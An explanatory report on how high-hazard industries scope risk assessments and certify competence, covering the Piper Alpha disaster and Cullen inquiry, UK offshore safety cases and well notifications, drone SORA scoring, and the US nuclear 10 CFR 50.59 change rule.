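# Risk assessment for each deployment and certified competence in high-hazard industries and AI development

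## Piper Alpha and the two questions it raised

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Explosions and fire destroyed it on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 men, the worst loss of life in the history of offshore oil. The public inquiry, under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, led Britain to require a written argument, backed by evidence, that each offshore installation is safe. Nuclear plants, blasting sites, building sites and aviation also have rules on written risk assessments and competent staff, but these differ a good deal on how much one document may cover and who needs a certificate. Companies that build and deploy AI systems face the same choices.

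### A permit for the job

Occidental, which ran the platform, began producing oil there in 1976 and added gas treatment two years later. Treating the gas produced condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, and two pumps, A and B, injected it into the oil pipeline to shore. On 6 July pump B was running and pump A was out of service for maintenance.

Maintenance on the platform required a permit to work, a signed form in which the people running a plant allow one job at one place and time and record what must stay shut off during the work. Pump A had two permits, one for the pump itself and one for its pressure relief valve, which lets fluid escape before the pressure can burst the pipework. The valve was one floor above the pump. That afternoon, workers removed it for testing and closed the open pipe with a metal blank, but they ran out of time to put the valve back before the shift ended.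 According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), the supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff.

At the handover, the two shifts discussed the pump but not the valve. Neither permit mentioned the other. Staff filed suspended permits in the safety office by trade, not by location, so a check there might not have turned up the valve permit either, as Macleod and Richardson point out in *Piper Alpha* (2018).

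Pump B stopped at about 21.45 and would not restart. The night shift knew that the maintenance planned for pump A had not begun, so bringing that pump back looked reasonable. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Background*, summarised testimony that a production supervisor collected pump A's permit and signed it off, and that the maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. The operators then put pump A back under pressure, condensate leaked past the blank, and at about 22.00 the condensate exploded. The inquiry thought this account the most likely but could not prove it, because most of the physical evidence lay on the seabed and none of the platform's senior managers had survived.

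### No argument for the platform

The inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate may have escaped. But three gas pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and by Sylvester-Evans's figures they held almost 2,000 tonnes. The blast broke through the firewalls, wrecked the control room and started an oil fire, which heated the gas lines until they burst, at about 22.20, 22.50 and 23.20. By then the steel had weakened so much that the main accommodation block slid into the sea with at least 81 men inside. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two crew members of a rescue boat. Smoke killed 109 of the 167.

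Several of Occidental's earlier decisions helped turn a leak into the loss of the platform, though some had a sensible local reason. The company put the gas equipment beside the control room and under the living quarters, and it never properly revisited a design that treated fire, not explosion, as the worst case. Managers kept the fire pumps on manual start so that the intakes could not suck in divers, who were in the water so often that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. On the night of the disaster, nobody could reach the pumps through the smoke. The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the helideck within about a minute.

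About a year before the disaster, an engineering report had warned management that a large gas fire could seriously hinder evacuation. Management thought such a fire unlikely and cited the platform's protective systems. But part of each gas line had no fire protection, and the lines would have taken days to empty.

A permit to work covers one job, so even a carefully completed permit would not have brought these facts together. Occidental had a document for the work on the relief valve, but nobody had written an argument that the platform as a whole, with its pipelines, divers, living quarters and unfinished maintenance, was safe to run.

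The job-level paperwork also mattered. The inquiry found that staff "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the permit procedure. Managers heard of no problems and assumed there were none, although a rigger had died on the platform in September 1987 in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses in permits and handovers. A document for the whole platform could also have gone unread and unchecked. Cullen therefore insisted on audits of what people do as well as what the procedures require.

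### Cullen's first recommendation

Cullen's report appeared in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require the company to submit to the regulator "a Safety Case in respect of each of its installations". Thompson and Taylor (2018) quote this with approval in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, though they think safety cases have since grown too long to be useful. The government accepted the report and moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. New regulations took effect from May 1993 (HSE).

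The term "safety case" is older than Piper Alpha. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) traces it to the 1972 Robens inquiry into workplace safety, which held that complying with regulations was not enough and that a company had to "make a case" that its system was safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British military aviation regulation *RA1205 Issue 8* divides it into claims, an explicit argument and a body of evidence. For an oil platform, one claim might be that the crew can survive a fire long enough to leave. The argument would be that a sealed refuge keeps out smoke for longer than an evacuation takes, and the evidence would include smoke tests and timed drills.

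According to the minister's statement in Hansard (1990), Cullen wanted the safety case to cover the company's system for managing safety, the control of major hazards, and the means of refuge, escape and rescue. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. That went further than the law for chemical plants on land, which only required companies to supply certain information. Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's new offshore division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that the regime was meant to stop people from examining single items of hardware or single activities "in isolation". People made that mistake with the fire pumps on Piper Alpha, which were set up in a way that looked safer to anyone thinking only about divers.

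### Hazard, risk and "reasonably practicable"

Safety law depends on distinguishing hazard from risk, which everyday speech mixes up. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* defines a hazard as something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. Risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. Propane under pressure is a hazard on every gas platform. The risk depends on how often it is likely to escape and ignite, and on how many people are nearby.

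A risk assessment is a written account of what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and what will prevent it. A safety case usually contains many risk assessments, along with an argument that the preventive measures they describe are together enough.

In British law, a company has done enough when it has reduced the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal set out the test in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may stop only when these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The company bears the burden of proof.

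HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of it is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE put the value of preventing one death at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices. Removing the risk of explosion therefore prevents deaths worth, on average:

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

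The injuries add £2,599, bringing the total to £9,283. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any measure that cost more than this. The ALARP test is stricter, because the company must pay for a measure unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE thinks a ratio of more than 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. A £50,000 measure that removed the risk would cost more than five times its benefit, but the company would still have to adopt it unless it could justify a lower ratio.

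The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate, and HSE warns that some can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If explosions at this plant were three times as likely as the assessor thought, the ceiling would rise from £93,000 to nearly £280,000. HSE does not accept such a calculation as proof on its own, or as an excuse for ignoring recognised good practice. Its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors are under review, but HSE does not intend to change the principles of its wider framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

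### Prescribing equipment or setting a goal

Before the Cullen report, offshore safety law was mostly prescriptive. A prescriptive rule names the required equipment or step, for example a certain type of shut-off valve on every gas pipeline. A company knows what to buy, and an inspector can check by looking. But the people who draft the rules cannot foresee everything. Macleod and Richardson argue that prescriptive rules also make people complacent, because they come to believe the rules and inspectors will keep them safe, and nobody deals with the dangers that the rules leave out.

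A goal-setting rule states the required result, and the company has to choose the means and show that they work. Hansard's *Offshore installations* records that after Piper Alpha, for example, Cullen advised against immediately requiring seabed valves, which would cut off the gas before it reached a burning platform. Companies would instead have to demonstrate in the safety case that they had adequately guarded against the hazards from their pipelines. One platform might need the valve, while another might do better to protect the pipe from fire or move it away from the living quarters.

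The contrast between prescription and goal-setting is less sharp in practice. Cullen expected some detailed prescriptive rules to remain, and the government had already made regulations on emergency shutdown valves. HSE also expects companies to follow recognised good practice where it exists, or show that their alternative is at least as effective, which reintroduces a good deal of prescription. Companies have the most freedom, and the hardest task, with complex plants and new technology, where no good practice exists yet and they have to weigh risk against cost from first principles.

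People need more skill under goal-setting regulation than under prescriptive rules. An inspector can check a prescriptive rule by recognising the right valve, but has to judge whether the argument in a safety case is sound. The company also needs someone who can write a sound safety case.

### Who does what, and the two questions

Five roles recur in every regime. The operating company is the organisation legally responsible for an installation, operation or system. Many laws call it the "operator" or "duty holder", and on Piper Alpha it was Occidental. Workers carry out the hazardous work. An assessor writes a risk assessment, and a reviewer checks one that somebody else wrote. Reviewers may work for the operating company, an outside firm or the regulator. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the law and, under a safety case regime, accepts or rejects the case. *The safety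 case in context* (2022), guidance from the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, states that the case belongs to the operating company even after the regulator has accepted it, and that the company must involve its workforce in preparing it.

The first question is whether a single risk assessment should cover a whole company, one installation, a type of operation or one operation. A generic assessment covers a type of operation, such as all pump overhauls, while a per-operation assessment is written for a particular job, place and time. The permit to work was Piper Alpha's nearest equivalent to a per-operation assessment.

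Cullen chose the whole installation as the unit to assess, and the accident shows why: a narrower assessment misses how jobs and equipment affect one another. It also shows that assessing the whole installation can miss temporary changes and dangers from outside. Three days before the explosion, Occidental had shut down part of the gas plant for maintenance and gone back to an older way of running the rest, so an assessment of normal operation would not have described the platform as it was that day. Oil from the neighbouring Tartan and Claymore platforms also flowed back onto Piper Alpha and fed the fire for most of an hour, and another company, Texaco, ran Tartan.

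The second question is who may write the assessment, who may check it and who may do the work. Competence means the knowledge, skill and experience to do a particular task properly, and there was too little of it at every level in 1988. New arrivals on Piper Alpha often got little more than a booklet, some of it out of date. Several survivors said nobody had shown them where the life rafts were or how to launch them. Platform managers had no training for an emergency on a neighbouring platform. In later remarks reported by Energy Voice, Cullen said that poor safety awareness is one of the factors behind accidents and that safety awareness depends on competence.

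Cullen also found that the government's own inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led", a finding the opposition MP Frank Dobson quoted in the Commons. The minister replied that inspectors were hard to recruit and that he had raised their pay by 23 per cent. By April 1992 Barrell's division had 226 staff, 108 of them inspectors. It wanted about 400 staff by 1994 because it would soon be judging a safety case for every installation in British waters.

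## How offshore law divides the assessment between installation and operation

Cullen took the whole installation as the unit to assess, but each new well brings hazards that nobody could have described when the company designed the platform. British law therefore requires two documents. The company that runs the installation must have an accepted safety case before operations begin. Before each well operation, the company responsible for the well must send the regulator a notification that includes a risk assessment for that work.

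Both duties are in the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which took effect on 19 July 2015 and put an EU directive into British law. Later amendments extended the regulations to carbon storage and hydrogen production at sea. The older 2005 regulations still apply in estuaries and other internal waters, according to HSE's guidance on the 2015 regulations. The regulator for offshore oil and gas is the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator.

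More than one company can be responsible for safety at the same offshore site. The operator of a production platform is responsible for its safety case, as is the owner of a mobile drilling rig. Each well also has a responsible company, called the "well operator". Oil companies often hire rigs, so during a single drilling job the rig owner may be responsible for the rig and the oil company for the well.

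### The safety case for the installation

A company planning a new production platform must first send the regulator a design notification, early enough to take account of any comments the regulator makes within three months. It must then submit a safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating. The owner of a mobile rig must submit a safety case at least three months before moving the rig into position to work in British waters.

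The safety case must show that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how severe each accident would be, and taken suitable measures against it. In the 2015 regulations, "major accident" covers fires, explosions and losses of well control that could kill or seriously injure someone, serious structural damage, some diving failures, and any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people. The safety case must also show that the company's management system is adequate and that someone sufficiently independent of the system audits it, though the auditor may be an employee.

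Much of the rest of the safety case is specific to the installation. The company gives the maximum number of people on board, the weather and sea conditions, the limits for safe use, the routes to a temporary refuge and the means of evacuating from it. It must also summarise how workers took part in preparing the case. One safety case can cover several production installations if the regulator approves this in writing.

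The owner of a mobile rig cannot know everywhere it will work. The safety case therefore covers the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform, and states the weather limits, seabed properties and locations within which the rig can work safely. These are the rig's assessed limits. Under the regulations, moving a production platform to a new location is a material change, which requires a revised safety case and the regulator's acceptance. The regulations have no such rule for a drilling rig, which moves as part of its normal work.

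Once the regulator has accepted a safety case, the company must follow the procedures in it that affect safety. A breach is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The company has a defence if following the procedure would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise the case. It must thoroughly review the case at least every five years. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* notes that a revision in between does not restart the five years, so a company cannot put off the full review by making frequent small updates.

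A revision that makes a material change to the safety case has no effect until the regulator accepts it, and the company normally has to submit it three months ahead. The regulations state that "no well operation constitutes a material change" to the safety case, so new wells do not have to wait for this process. The company puts details specific to each well in the notification.

### What a well notification contains

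A well operation means drilling a well, or doing anything else to it that could accidentally release fluids and so risk a major accident. The well operator must normally notify the regulator at least 21 days before starting. The notice period is ten days for work from a production platform that involves no drilling but puts hollow pipe into the well or alters its construction. All well operations from a mobile rig or another vessel require 21 days' notice.

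Schedule 9 to the regulations, *Particulars to be included in a notification of well operations*, lists the required contents in 16 numbered items. The company describes the planned work, its start and finish dates, and the state in which it will leave the well. It also lists the barriers against loss of well control, meaning an uncontrolled flow of oil, gas or water from the rock. The main barriers are drilling fluid heavy enough to hold back the pressure below, cement around the steel pipe, and valves and other equipment that can close the well. For a new well, the company adds the planned path, the rock layers and fluids it will pass through, the positions of nearby wells and the method for avoiding them. For an existing well, the company provides a diagram and describes the well's history and state of repair.

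Item 12 is the risk assessment, which must cover the particular hazards of the operation, the hazards underground, any other dangerous work at the same time, and the control measures. Item 11 is a report by the well examiner, an independent person who checks the design and the work, and an account of what the company did in response. After considering the examiner's reports, the company must also state that its management of the well's risks is suitable for all the conditions it anticipates.

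Several items in the notification cover only what the safety case leaves out. For instance, the well operator describes equipment that the safety case does not mention, and emergency arrangements for a major environmental incident if the rig's case lacks them. The well operator therefore has to know what is in the safety case, which another company may have written. It must also give the notification to the company responsible for the installation, which keeps a copy on board.

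When two installations work together in a way that could materially affect the risk on either of them, the companies must send a further notification, again 21 days ahead. This notification covers the kind of danger that Texaco's neighbouring platform posed to Piper Alpha, but only for joint operations. Production platforms that merely share a pipeline must address that risk in their safety cases.

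### Notification without consent

Until 30 June 1996, a company needed HSE's written consent to drill a well, fit it out for production or abandon it, and had to apply 28 days ahead. Since 1 July 1996 it has only had to notify the regulator. Companies still ask when their notifications will be approved. *Understanding offshore oil and gas well notifications* (2021), written by the Offshore Major Accident Regulator for its staff, explains that no approval is given. The company receives an acknowledgement that its documents have arrived, and it may start when the notice period ends if it is safe to do so.

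According to the regulator's internal *Framework Diagram* (2023), a wells specialist chooses one of three levels of inspection for a notification and checks that the required information is present and adequate. The specialist settles minor points directly with the company. If the measures against a major accident are insufficient and the work needs to be stopped, the regulator sends an objection once managers up to the head of the unit have agreed to it. The company may not begin until the regulator lifts the objection, and an appeal to the minister does not suspend it.

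Before the 2015 regulations introduced this power, inspectors had to use a general power to prohibit activities that they thought carried a risk of serious personal injury. Because the company can appeal an objection, the 2021 guidance requires "substantial" reasons based on evident risk. An inspector who thinks a plan is mediocre but not clearly dangerous may therefore have no basis for stopping it.

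If the regulator says nothing, the company can legally start, but the regulator has not judged the well to be safe. According to the guidance, "absence of enforcement action against a notified operation is not implied consent". The well operator, its contractors and the examiner it appointed decide whether to drill, and the well operator is responsible for the safety of the well. If the well later blows out, the company cannot claim that the regulator approved it.

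The drawback of notification is that a well goes ahead unless somebody finds the fault in time, whereas under a consent system an inspector who falls behind delays the well. The regulator can also agree to shorten the notice period, though this does require its written authorisation. But a consent system gives the company a reason to work towards the inspector's signature, and it leaves the regulator partly answerable for a plan that the company knows better.

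The regulator, HSE, continues to receive information after the work begins. Under *Part IV Wells*, a part of the 1996 regulations on well design, the well operator sends HSE reports weekly unless they agree on another interval. Inspectors also visit installations, where they check whether the company is complying with the law under HSE's inspection guide on well testing (2026). Other authorities still issue consents for their own purposes. *UKCS Well Decommissioning Regulation* (2024), from NSTA, the body that licenses oil and gas extraction, covers consents and permits as well as the notification for plugging an old well.

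### Routine work under one notification

Much of the work on existing wells is wireline work, in which a crew lowers a tool into the well on a wire or cable to take measurements, clear debris or replace a valve. The industry used to think that many of these jobs needed no notification. The regulator's legal advice was that they needed it because they could release fluids from the well. Taken literally, this advice would require 21 days' notice for each routine measurement, which is more than some jobs that alter the well require.

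The regulator agreed to accept one "one-off" notification for all such work on an installation. Under the 2021 guidance, the jobs must follow standard procedures, put no tubing through the wellhead (the fitting at the top of the well) and leave the well's configuration unchanged. The regulator also lists the jobs that qualify. They include replacing a gas-lift valve, which lets gas into the well to help raise the oil, but fitting one for the first time needs its own ten-day notification. A like-for-like replacement of the "tree", the set of valves on top of the well, also qualifies, but fitting a different model needs its own ten-day notification.

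The one-off notification contains a generic assessment. The company describes classes of well instead of individual wells, with typical diagrams and the worst conditions in the reservoir. It does not have to give dates, or any well's history or state of repair. If the installation's safety case already covers the risks of wireline work, the company only has to refer to the relevant section. The well examiner reviews the standard procedures and checks whether they suit the listed jobs.

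The generic assessment is cautious about pressure because it assumes the worst reservoir conditions. But it doesn't show the regulator whether a particular well's steel pipe has corroded more than the pipe in other wells of its class, so the company has to find that out before it sends a crew. Under the guidance, the company should treat any departure from its stated barriers, or from the stated use of its pressure-control equipment, as a material change and notify the regulator, even if the departure affects only one job in one well. It should also review the notification periodically.

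### Three changes to one well

Suppose an oil company has hired a mobile rig and notified the regulator that it plans to drill a well into a particular layer of sandstone. Partway down, the drill pipe sticks and the crew cannot free it. The company decides to side-track, which means drilling a new branch from the side of the existing hole to reach the same sandstone.

Because the geological objective has not changed and a mechanical problem forced the new route, the regulator can accept this as a material change to the existing notification. The company must consult the well examiner about the change and notify the regulator as soon as practicable, including the examiner's report. If the report is not ready, the company should send the notification without it. The regulations do not require another 21-day wait, but the regulator can object to the change.

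The sandstone turns out to hold little oil, and the company's geologists want to try a different reservoir to the east. The rig and the upper part of the well stay the same, but the new target has a different geological objective, so the company normally has to submit a new notification and wait another 21 days. The regulator may agree to a shorter period. The company could have avoided the second notification by including enough detail about the new target in the first, so companies have a good reason to plan for alternative targets in advance.

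On the way to the second target, the pressures in the rock prove hard to handle, and the company wants to switch to managed-pressure drilling. In conventional drilling, the crew relies mainly on the weight of the drilling fluid to hold back the pressure. In managed-pressure drilling, the crew also adjusts the pressure with special equipment at the top of a closed system. Although the target stays the same, the switch changes the risks and effectively requires rewriting the drilling programme, so the regulator's guidance includes it as an example of a change that needs a new notification.

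Under these rules, the amount of extra drilling matters little. The first side-track might be longer than the second and still need less paperwork. Switching to a different rig also counts only as a material change, and a company unsure which rig it will get can list the likely ones at the start. None of the drilling alters the rig's safety case, though fitting equipment for managed-pressure drilling might, if it materially changes the rig.

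### The independent and competent person

The well examiner's work begins before the company adopts a design and continues until it abandons the well. The examiner can look at the well, a similar well, the geological information and the work in progress, and reports findings and recommends remedies. The examiner has no veto, but the company must take "appropriate action" after a report and record it. The examiner reports any breach of the scheme to the company, not to the regulator. The notification to the regulator does include the examiner's report on the planned operation and the company's response.

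The law requires an "independent and competent person". The 2015 regulations set two conditions for independence. Examiners must not examine any aspect of the well for which they are or have been responsible, or anything else on which their objectivity may be compromised. They must also be sufficiently independent of any management system that is or has been responsible for what they examine. An engineer who designed a well's cementing cannot examine that cementing, even after moving to another department. The 1996 regulations were looser. In *Part IV Wells*, past responsibility ruled out examiners only if it might compromise their objectivity.

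Both versions require the examiner to be independent of the people who made the decisions, but not to come from an outside firm. A large company may be able to arrange this internally, but a small one may not.

The test of competence is shorter. The examiner needs "such reasonable technical competence as is sufficient" to do the job. An organisation acting as examiner must have enough suitably qualified and experienced staff, who must also be independent. The regulations do not mention an examination, a certificate or a register of approved examiners. The company chooses the examiner and must record the principles and criteria it used. This is close to qualification, in which an employer documents its own finding that a person is competent for a task. In certification, an outside body makes that finding, usually after an examination.

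A flexible test suits work that varies this much, because someone competent to examine a simple gas well may not be competent to examine a hot, high-pressure one, and a general certificate would not show the difference. But the company applying the test also wants to drill, and the law gives it little detail to work from. The trade association Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) covers the independence and competence of examiners in its *Guidelines for Well Operators on Well Examination*, now in a third issue. The regulator, HSE, still lists independent examination among its concerns about wells, along with competence for complex work such as managed-pressure drilling.

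The law treats well workers similarly. According to HSE's guide to the well regulations (2008), they become competent through information, instruction, training and supervision, which leaves employers to judge their competence.

### The installation manager

One person on board is in charge of the work that the safety case and the notification cover. British law did not always require this. In 1965 the drilling barge Sea Gem, working for BP, made the first gas discovery in the British part of the North Sea. On 27 December that year it collapsed and sank while the crew was preparing to move it, and 13 men died. The inquiry concluded that steel tie bars supporting the hull had probably fractured. It also recommended that each rig have one person with undisputed authority.

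Parliament responded with the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971, which required companies to register their installations, appoint a manager for each one and notify the government of the appointment. The offshore installation manager had general responsibility for safety, health and welfare on board, and for order and discipline where these affected safety. The main duty is now in regulations of 1995, which require the company to keep the installation under the charge of a competent person at all times, give that person adequate resources, and make sure everyone on board can find out who it is.

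As with the well examiner, the law leaves the company to judge whether the manager is competent. Cullen found that the manager on Piper Alpha had not taken charge of getting people off the platform, and recommended that companies give particular weight to command ability in an emergency when they select managers.

### Norway, Australia and the United States

Norway's Management Regulations still require a company to obtain the regulator's consent at certain stages, including before exploration drilling, before using a new installation, and before major conversions or diving work. The regulator gives consent when it is confident, based on the application, that the company can carry out the activity within the law. It does not approve every technical detail, and the company remains responsible. Companies must carry out risk analyses and use them in their decisions, but Norway does not have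 a British-style safety case.

In Australia, a company needs the regulator, NOPSEMA, to accept both a safety case for each facility and a well operations management plan, in which the company shows how it will keep the risks from its wells as low as reasonably practicable. The company must revise the plan at least every five years. One plan can cover several wells, so each well does not necessarily need a separate decision.

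The United States has the most specific requirements of the four. Under Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company needs written approval before it drills, side-tracks or deepens a well, and must apply again if it revises the drilling plan. All three changes in the example above would need the regulator's approval. But approval does not guarantee safety. In April 2010 the regulator approved BP's procedure for temporarily closing the Macondo well, and four days later the well blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig.

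After that disaster, the United States required companies to adopt a safety and environmental management system. The system includes a hazards analysis for each facility and a job safety analysis for individual tasks. The job safety analysis is a short document that lists the steps of a job, the hazards of each step, and the measures against them. The crew's supervisor conducts and signs it, the workers also sign it, and the person in charge of the facility approves it before the job starts. Of these offshore rules, the job safety analysis requirement comes closest to a risk assessment for each operation.

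However, the rule lets the person in charge of a job decide that it does not need a new analysis each time, if the crew does the job regularly and the people, procedures, equipment and surroundings have not changed.

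## When a new operation needs a new assessment

Even a job that a crew does regularly is never exactly the same twice. The weather differs, a valve is a year older, or someone on the crew is new. Every regime therefore has to decide which differences require a new assessment.

Two operations can be treated as the same if every assumption in one risk assessment is true of both. These assumptions cover the hazards, equipment, surroundings, people and safeguards. Together they set the assessed limits, which are the range of conditions the assessment covers. A new operation needs a new assessment only if it falls outside these limits, but somebody has to check whether it does.

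Under this definition, the size of "an operation" depends partly on how the assessor wrote the assessment. For drones, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) allows an operation to be "a single flight or multiple sequential and/or simultaneous flights", as long as one assessment covers them all. A company can set wide limits and fly for years under one assessment, but it must show that the riskiest flight within those limits is safe enough. Narrower limits require fewer safeguards but more paperwork.

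### Scoring a drone flight

European and British rules sort drone flights into three categories. Low-risk "open" flights need no advance permission. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying people, fall into a "certified" category with rules closer to those for crewed aircraft. For the "specific" category in between, the operator normally has to assess the risk and obtain an authorisation.

The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. The British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), sets out its own adaptation of that version in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

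SORA is meant to keep drones from posing more risk to people not involved in the flight than crewed aircraft do. EASA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per ten million flight hours where pilots are responsible for avoiding other aircraft, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers separate them.

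The company first describes the operation, including the drone, the crew and the space where the drone will fly. It then adds a margin around that space for correcting mistakes, and beyond the margin a strip of ground where a failing drone should come down. Under the simplest rule, the strip's width equals the drone's flying height.

Next, the company scores the ground risk from 1 to 10, using the drone's size and top speed and the population density below. It has to use the density of the most crowded part of the area, so one hamlet at the edge of a large farm raises the score for the whole operation. The company can then subtract points for measures that protect people on the ground, with one point for each roughly tenfold cut in the number of people at risk.

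The air risk runs from class a to class d and reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. The company looks up both scores in a table to find the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. The SAIL determines how robustly the company must meet 17 safety objectives, on matters such as crew training, maintenance and the radio link. At low robustness, the company generally only declares that it meets the objective. At medium robustness it usually has to supply evidence, and at high robustness the authority, or a body it appoints, verifies the claim.

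### One inspection in two places

Suppose a company inspects power lines with a drone two metres across that has a top speed of 20 metres per second. The pilot keeps the drone in sight and flies in uncontrolled airspace. British rules initially put such airspace in class c, then lower it to b because the pilot can see other aircraft coming. The company flies the same inspection over large fields and then over a town, without any special protection for people below.

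| | Farmland | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Highest population density (people per km²) | under 5 | under 5,000 |
| Ground risk | 3 | 6 |
| Air risk | b | b |
| SAIL | II | V |
| Objectives not required | 6 | 0 |
| Objectives at low robustness | 10 | 0 |
| Objectives at medium robustness | 1 | 3 |
| Objectives at high robustness | 0 | 14 |

The drone, pilot and task are the same, but the town flight needs far stronger proof. In the EU, the authority can accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements for the farmland flight. For the town flight, at SAIL V, the drone should have a type certificate from EASA, the kind of approval that crewed aircraft designs need. A small inspection firm probably could not get one.

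The company can instead reduce the risk in the town. If it shows that the drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house, it can subtract one point from the ground risk score, or two with stronger evidence. A parachute that softens the impact can take off another point. With all three points off, the town flight scores 3 and returns to SAIL II. The company then has to prove that the roofs will protect people indoors and that the parachute will work as it assumes.

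A change in how the company flies can matter as much as a change in where it flies. If the company flies the drone over the farmland beyond the pilot's sight and has no other way to reduce the air risk, that risk stays at c and the operation rises from SAIL II to SAIL IV.

SORA also covers the surrounding area, in case the drone escapes. That area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of five kilometres. For the farmland flight, low-robustness containment is enough if the average density in that area is under 500 people per square kilometre. The company needs medium containment if a nearby town pushes the average above 500, and high containment if there is a crowd of more than 40,000 within a kilometre. The town flight needs only low containment in every case, because at SAIL V the company has already had to provide strong evidence that it will keep control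 of the drone.

These scores look more exact than they are. The population bands are wide, and moving an operation from an area with 4,900 people per square kilometre to one with 5,100 raises its score by one point. The CAA is still working with JARUS to update the accident data and check the assumptions behind the safety targets. SORA also leaves out some kinds of harm, including damage to critical infrastructure, which would matter to the owner of the power line.

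The rules also change. Until recently, the British ground score depended on the highest speed the drone could reach, even if the company planned to fly slowly. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM*, the latest British revision lets a company lower the score by enforcing a speed limit through software or a mechanical device. The revised text applies from 1 October 2026.

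### Standard scenarios

Many flights are so alike that each company would write nearly the same SORA. EASA therefore tells companies to check first whether a standard scenario covers the flight. A standard scenario is a list of conditions based on the regulator's assessment of one type of flight. The drone must carry the right class label, and the company declares that it will keep to the conditions.

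One scenario covers flights within the pilot's sight over ground that the company has closed to outsiders. The drone must fly slower than five metres per second, and the pilot needs a certificate of theoretical knowledge. For flights at 120 metres, the buffer on the ground must be at least 25 metres wide if the drone weighs up to 10 kilograms, and at least 60 metres if it is heavier.

EASA also publishes pre-defined risk assessments, which supply the analysis for a type of flight. The company must still apply for an authorisation and show that its flight fits. In Britain, a company pays for the authorisation each year. heliguy's *UK CAA releases 2025/26 Scheme of Charges for drone operators* reported that the fee for one common type of authorisation rose from £234 to £500 in April 2025.

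A standard scenario is a generic assessment with its limits written as rules. It resembles the one-off well notification for routine wireline work, except that the regulator does the assessing. The company needs less skill, because it only has to check whether its flight meets the conditions. But the limits are rigid. A flight at six metres per second is hardly more dangerous than one at four, but it falls outside the scenario, so the company must get permission another way.

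### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant does much the same thing every day for decades, so assessing each day's operation would add little. The danger comes from changes to the plant. In the United States, the company that runs a plant describes its design, procedures and accident analyses in a final safety analysis report, which supports the plant's licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets the company change the plant without prior approval if the change stays within limits set in the report.

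The rule is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually called 10 CFR 50.59. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the company must obtain a licence amendment first if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Would accidents that the report already covers become more than minimally more frequent?
- Would equipment important to safety become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
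- Would the consequences of a known accident become more than minimally worse?
- Would the consequences of an equipment malfunction become more than minimally worse?
- Could an accident of a new type happen?
- Could equipment important to safety malfunction with a new result?
- Would the change exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel?
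- Would the company depart from the method of analysis that it used to show the plant was safe?

The company also needs an amendment if it wants to alter the technical specifications, the operating limits in the licence itself. A change can need an amendment and still be safe. For example, a plant might replace an automatic valve with one that a person opens by hand, and the new valve might be safe. But the NRC accepted the plant with an automatic valve, so if the change increases the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally, the NRC has to consider it again.

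When every answer is "no", the company writes down why and makes the change. It must report these changes to the NRC at least every 24 months, with a summary of each evaluation. It keeps records of equipment changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years.

10 CFR 50.59 is the clearest example of assessed limits in the regimes discussed here. The company has a written baseline, compares a change with it by answering fixed questions, and must record the answers. This tests whether the company can keep relying on an old assessment, whereas under SORA a new place gets a new score.

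The rule's weakness is that the company answers the questions itself. Southern California Edison used the rule to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, large heat exchangers that turn water into steam for the turbines. Work started in 2009 on one reactor and 2010 on the other. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reported that one generator leaked slightly in 2012, a year after installation, and that inspectors found premature wear in both units. The NRC blamed vibration caused by changes to the design. The plant closed for good in 2013.

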